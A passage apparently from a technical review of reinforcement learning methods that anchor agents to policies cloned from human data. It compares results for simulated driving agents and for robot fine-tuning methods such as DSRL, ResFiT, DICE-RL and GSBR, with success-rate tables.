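| 52 days (SMART) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Anchoring to half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, and more data hardly helped. But anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the agent trained without human data. With only ten minutes of data, the total collision rate, regardless of fault, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

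The remaining collisions were also milder. Among collisions that were the agent's fault, the anchor cut the share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%, or from about 50 such crashes per 10,000 scenes to about one. Much of the difference comes from how fast the agents drive. Training usually discounts later rewards, so an unanchored agent rushes and finishes in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for an anchored one. The reward had no term for driving at a normal speed or leaving a gap, so the agent got both behaviors from the anchor.

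The anchored agents drove substantially better than the cloned drivers they were anchored to, so they did not simply inherit the clones' mistakes. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, tested this by varying the anchor's quality. On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, their smallest anchor scored 0.64, but the agent trained with it scored 0.73. Agents trained with better anchors scored about the same. A weak anchor was therefore enough to guide the agent toward realistic driving, though the best agent, at 0.74, still scored below the strongest imitation model, at 0.77.

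Chang and colleagues also compared the KL penalty with a simpler reward for choosing actions that have high probability under the anchor. Realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.69 with the task reward and the likelihood reward, and 0.73 with the task reward and the KL penalty. The likelihood reward lacks the entropy part of KL divergence, so it favours the most common human action and removes the variety of real traffic.

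All these results come from simulation, and recorded drivers do not react to the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how sensitive their results are to properties of the anchor such as its randomness. On the 200 most difficult scenes they could find, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, although in some of these scenes a recorded car cut in so sharply that avoiding it was almost impossible.

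## Robots fine-tuned from demonstrations

The simulated drivers could practise for 20 billion steps. A real robot has to physically carry out each attempt, and a person often has to reset the objects and record whether the attempt succeeded, so training may last only a few dozen or a few hundred attempts. Developers therefore usually clone a policy from human demonstrations and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

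A robot's actions are continuous, so developers can measure how far each one is from the actions people demonstrated. A grasp one centimetre to the left of a demonstrated one is a small departure, even if no demonstrator used it. A KL penalty measures only how unlikely that grasp is under the anchor, and an anchor trained to imitate the demonstrations can be overconfident and give the grasp almost no probability.

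Many cloned robot policies are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Sampling an action from such a model is easy, but calculating the exact probability of a given action, which a KL penalty requires, is harder. Many fine-tuning methods therefore freeze the cloned policy and use its sampled actions to limit what the agent can do. The frozen policy then acts as the anchor even though the training objective has no KL term.

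### Selecting a behaviour and refining it

*GSBR* (Xu, Berg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to improve a cloned policy. In mode selection, the agent keeps only the best of the behaviours the policy already shows. In local refinement, it adjusts a behaviour slightly beyond anything the policy would do.

Suppose two objects stand 20 cm apart, and the cloned policy reaches for each half the time. The right-hand object is the target. The policy always grasps within 1 cm of an object's centre, but the most secure grasp is 1.5 cm to the right of the target's centre. The agent should always reach for the target (mode selection) and grasp it 0.5 cm beyond the policy's usual range (local refinement).

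| Limit on the agent | Always reach for the target | Move the grasp 0.5 cm past the usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance from the policy's samples | Penalty of about 200 | Penalty rises to about 232 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 nats | Depends on how fast the anchor's probability falls |
| Hard support limit | Free | Forbidden |
| Squared distance from the policy's usual range | Free | Penalty of 0.25 |

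The first penalty is lowest midway between the objects, at about 100, where there is nothing to grasp. TD3+BC, a common method, uses this kind of penalty. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, training with TD3+BC lowered the cloned policy's success rate from 84% to 56%.

RLT, a more recent method, draws one action from the cloned policy and penalises the agent for moving away from that action. This avoids the pull towards the midpoint. But whenever the drawn action reaches for the wrong object, reaching for the target instead adds a penalty of about 400, so the agent has an incentive to keep making the policy's mistakes about as often as before.

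### Steering a frozen policy

Some diffusion models add no further randomness after the starting noise, so each noise vector leads to exactly one action. The robot normally draws this vector at random. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) instead train a small second policy to choose the vector, without changing the cloned model. They call this diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL). If some vectors lead to the left-hand object and others to the right-hand one, the second policy can learn to pick only those that lead to the right-hand object.

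DSRL works much like a hard support limit. The frozen model still produces every action, so the agent can select freely among the model's behaviours but cannot move a grasp to a place the model never reaches. This limit cannot be relaxed by lowering β, because DSRL has no such parameter. This assumes that the noise stays within the range the model was trained on, since a network can respond unpredictably to extreme inputs.

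Within that limit, DSRL can improve a real robot quickly. One cloned policy put a cube in a bowl in two of ten attempts, and after about 40 training episodes with DSRL it succeeded in nine of ten. RLPD, which learned from the same demonstrations without a cloned policy, never succeeded. DSRL also worked on pi-0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. Pi-0 plans 50 actions at a time, each made up of 32 numbers, and searching directly over all 1,600 numbers would be difficult with so few attempts.

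On a simulated task with a can, the researchers cloned policies from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. The policies' initial success rates differed considerably, but DSRL brought all three to about the same level. Only the policy cloned from inexperienced operators slowed training, and only at first. The researchers conclude that DSRL works as long as the cloned policy sometimes solves the task.

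Later work speeds up the search. Several noise vectors can lead to the same action, while similar vectors can lead to different ones, so an estimate of an action's value is little direct help in choosing the noise. *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning a shared representation of noise and actions, and reports two to three times the performance of earlier methods on some difficult tasks. When this method steers the noise, the frozen model still determines which actions are possible. Retraining the whole generative policy, as *OGPO* (2026) proposes, can remove that restriction.

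### Adding corrections to a frozen policy

Residual reinforcement learning makes the opposite tradeoff. At each step, the frozen policy proposes an action and a small second policy adds a correction. If corrections are limited to 2 cm, the agent can improve its grasp in the earlier example but cannot switch objects when the frozen policy reaches for the wrong one.

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, used this approach, which they call ResFiT, on a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The frozen policy planned 870 numbers at a time, but the correction had only 29, one for each joint, so it was much easier to learn. In simulation, ResFiT reached near-perfect success on all five tasks. Its results on the real robot were lower but still far above the cloned policy's:

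| Method | Real task | Success before | Success after | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL | Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | About 40 |
| DSRL with pi-0 | Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| DSRL with pi-0 | Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |
| ResFiT | Put a woolly ball in a box | 14% | 64% | 134 |
| ResFiT | Pass a package between hands | 23% | 64% | 343 |

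The spoon result could be chance, but the other gains are large. For the ResFiT results, Ankile and colleagues ran the old and new policies from matching starting positions without telling the evaluator which policy was running. The table cannot show which method is better, because the robots and tasks differ.

The humanoid mostly failed with the ball because its hand hovered or missed the grasp, which a small correction can fix. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find "fundamentally different strategies or skills" while remaining stable. They did not test this limit on a task that required a different strategy, so it is a judgement about the method's design.

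They also found that the frozen policy made training safer. Without it, agents learned movements that were faster but more aggressive and unsuitable for a real robot, much as unanchored driving agents rushed to their destinations. For future work, they suggest training the improved behaviour back into the frozen policy and then learning new corrections. This would move the anchor, so the limit would apply to each round of corrections rather than to the whole of training.

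### Narrowing the policy on purpose

Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, argue that when attempts are expensive, reinforcement learning should mainly concentrate a cloned policy on its successful behaviours. Their method, DICE-RL, combines selection with small corrections:

1. The frozen policy turns several noise vectors into candidate sequences of actions.
2. A second policy adds a correction to each candidate.
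3. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest estimated value.

During training, a penalty proportional to the square of the correction's size keeps the agent near the cloned policy. The penalty switches off when the corrected action has a higher estimated value than the original action and the estimate is consistent with the rewards the robot has earned. Without this second condition, the agent could abandon the cloned policy because of an overoptimistic estimate.

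On Tool Hang, a simulated precision-insertion task, DICE-RL raised success from 45% to over 90% within about 2,000 episodes, starting from only 50 demonstrations. It also learned to reliably perform three tasks on a real robot: inserting a gear with a tolerance of about 1 mm, screwing in a light bulb, and threading a belt around two pulleys. The agent's actions became less varied mainly at moments critical to success, such as just before an insertion, and stayed more varied while the arm moved through free space.

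In Sun and Song's tests, ResFiT did well on the easier tasks but collapsed on the longer ones. They suggest that it explored too far because it had no penalty for large corrections. Ankile and colleagues had obtained near-perfect results on other long tasks, but they used 300 to 1,000 demonstrations per task, while Sun and Song used 20 to 50. A penalty may therefore matter more when the cloned policy is weaker.

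### A penalty based on distance

GSBR (geometric support behaviour regularisation), Xu and colleagues' own method, is designed to allow both kinds of improvement. It estimates the cloned policy's range from a handful of sampled actions, usually eight. For each sample, it finds the distance to the nearest other sample, and it uses these distances to set a radius r. Every action within r of at least one sample is free. For any other action the penalty is

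(distance to the nearest sample − r)²

multiplied by a weight that sets its strength. If r is 0.5 cm, a grasp 0.8 cm from the nearest sample has a penalty of 0.09 before weighting, while one 5 cm away has a penalty of 20.25. The agent can leave the range when the expected gain is worth it, but large departures, where its value estimates are least reliable, need a much larger gain.

Unlike KL, this penalty does not depend on how often the cloned policy shows a behaviour, as long as the behaviour appears among the samples. If the policy reaches for the target 10% of the time, all eight samples miss it 43% of the time, and the penalty then treats the target as far out of range. With 32 samples, this happens about 3% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

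They compared GSBR with seven other methods on 19 simulated tasks from four benchmarks. The table gives average success rates, with a separate column for five tasks in which a robot arm must rearrange three cubes.

| Method | Use of the cloned policy | All 19 tasks | Cube tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | | 33% | 0% |
| BFN | Picks the best of several samples | 77% | 69% |
| DSRL | Steers the noise | 82% | 67% |
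| Residual policy | Adds a limited correction to one sample | 83% | 68% |
| EXPO-FT | Adds limited corrections and picks the best result | 89% | 80% |
| DICE-RL | Adds penalised corrections and picks the best result | 75% | 40% |
| TD3+BC | Penalises distance from the average sample | 79% | 73% |
| RLT | Penalises distance from one random sample | 92% | 90% |
| GSBR | Penalises distance from the estimated range | 95% | 99% |

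The methods that only select or only refine averaged between 77% and 83%. EXPO-FT does both and reached 89%, which fits the idea that doing both helps. DICE-RL also does both but had the lowest average of the trained agents, so other details of a method matter too. It failed almost completely on three cube tasks, perhaps because the cloned policy never succeeded at them and so gave DICE-RL no successful behaviour to concentrate on.

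One cube task accounts for about two-thirds of GSBR's lead over RLT in success rate. On that task GSBR succeeded 95% of the time, while RLT averaged 58% over three runs with a standard error of 29 points, consistent with two runs at 87% and one at zero. GSBR's lead in speed is spread across more tasks, with more successful attempts per hour than RLT on 16 of the 19. When Xu and colleagues scaled throughput so that the best method on each task scored 1, GSBR averaged 0.95 and RLT 0.77.

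GSBR's advantage was smallest on LIBERO, the only benchmark in the comparison that used a large pretrained robot model, pi-0.5. GSBR succeeded 85% of the time there and RLT 86%, while GSBR's throughput score was 0.86 and DSRL's was 0.84. Xu and colleagues also tuned GSBR more extensively than some of its rivals. They tried up to 30 combinations of its two settings per task, compared with three values for DSRL.

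On the cube tasks, setting the radius to zero, so that the penalty pulled the agent towards individual samples, cut throughput by about a third. Throughput was also 7% to 9% lower with 16 or 32 samples than with eight. In one state that the researchers examined closely, the trained agent chose an action just outside the cloned policy's range, as intended.

The cube results also show that an agent can learn to succeed even when its anchor always fails. The demonstrations for these tasks showed exploratory play, so the cloned policy had probably learned many of the necessary movements without learning to combine them for a particular goal. The reward could then teach the agent which movements to use. All of these results come from simulation, and Xu and colleagues name tests on real robots as a next step.

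### Widening the cloned policy first

If the cloned policy limits the agent, starting from a policy with a wider range of actions should produce a better agent. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, by Wagenmaker and colleagues, tests this by adding noise where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. Adding equal noise everywhere would also restore actions that ordinary cloning misses, but the noise would have to be weak because it disrupts behaviour the policy has learned well.

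The researchers cloned three kinds of policy from demonstrations of 16 simulated kitchen tasks. They then used the policy's own attempts at each task to learn a value estimate, which chose the best of several sampled actions at every step. The policies started out almost equally good but ended far apart:

| Cloned policy | Success before | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
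| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| More noise where uncertain | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

Doubling the number of attempts added only three points for the ordinary policy and eight for the widened one. This suggests the ordinary policy's narrow range limited it more than a lack of experience did.

A small test on a real robot arm gave a similar result. After ten demonstrations and 100 attempts per task, the ordinary policy put a toy corn cob in a pot in 5 of 20 trials, and the widened policy did so in 13. The ordinary policy picked up a banana, which had not appeared in the demonstrations, in 10 of 20 trials, and the widened policy in 16. The widened policy already led before fine-tuning, by 7 to 3 on the corn task and 4 to 2 on the banana task, so the final gap does not come entirely from fine-tuning.

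One experiment separates the policy's role in exploration from its role in limiting the final agent. On a simulated lifting task, the researchers used one policy to collect the attempts for the value estimate and another to propose actions afterwards:

| Policy that collected attempts | Policy that proposed actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 68.1% |
| Ordinary | Widened | 82.7% |
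| Widened | Widened | 81.3% |
| Widened | Ordinary | 29.4% |

The widened policy helped only when it proposed the final actions, so its advantage came from giving the agent more actions to choose from, not from collecting better experience. This is one of the clearest signs in robotics that the anchor can limit an agent, although here it does so as a fixed source of actions rather than through a penalty.

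Widening the policy sometimes speeds up fine-tuning without raising the final level of performance. On two easier tasks, both the widened and the ordinary policy reached 75% success when fine-tuned with DSRL, but the widened policy needed about half as many samples. On a set of kitchen tasks, however, DSRL learned efficiently only from the widened policy.

Extra variety can also make training harder. Sun and Song cloned policies for a two-armed transport task from either skilled operators or a mixed group. The mixed group's policy was better at first and proposed high-value actions more often, but it ended up worse after fine-tuning. Its failures were more varied, so the agent had more kinds of mistakes to correct. The best policies to fine-tune came from partway through cloning, when their failures had become less varied but they still proposed many good actions.

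### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In a task that involved moving a can to a pot, the policy went beyond refining what it had already learned and began to push the can instead of grasping it, a behaviour absent from its earlier training. They call this "pushcut".

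This shows that a policy that starts from cloned weights can learn a strategy nobody demonstrated. It would be evidence against a limit set by the anchor only if training also penalised departures from the cloned policy. *SimpleVLA-RL* also included changes designed to increase exploration, which may have helped the policy discover pushing.

Whether a frozen policy would rule out such a discovery depends on the method. DSRL could find pushing only if some choice of noise already made the model push. Distance penalties and limited corrections are less strict, because they apply to each action separately and small departures can add up. Suppose an agent moves its gripper 0.5 cm further right than the frozen policy proposes at each of 40 steps, and the policy does not steer back. The gripper ends up 20 cm from where it would otherwise have gone. Under a squared-distance penalty with no free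 radius, the total penalty for the 40 small departures is 10, while the penalty for a single 20 cm jump is 400. However, the frozen policy would probably keep proposing a grasp, so the agent would have to override it at every step, and it would need some early reward for pushing to make that worthwhile.
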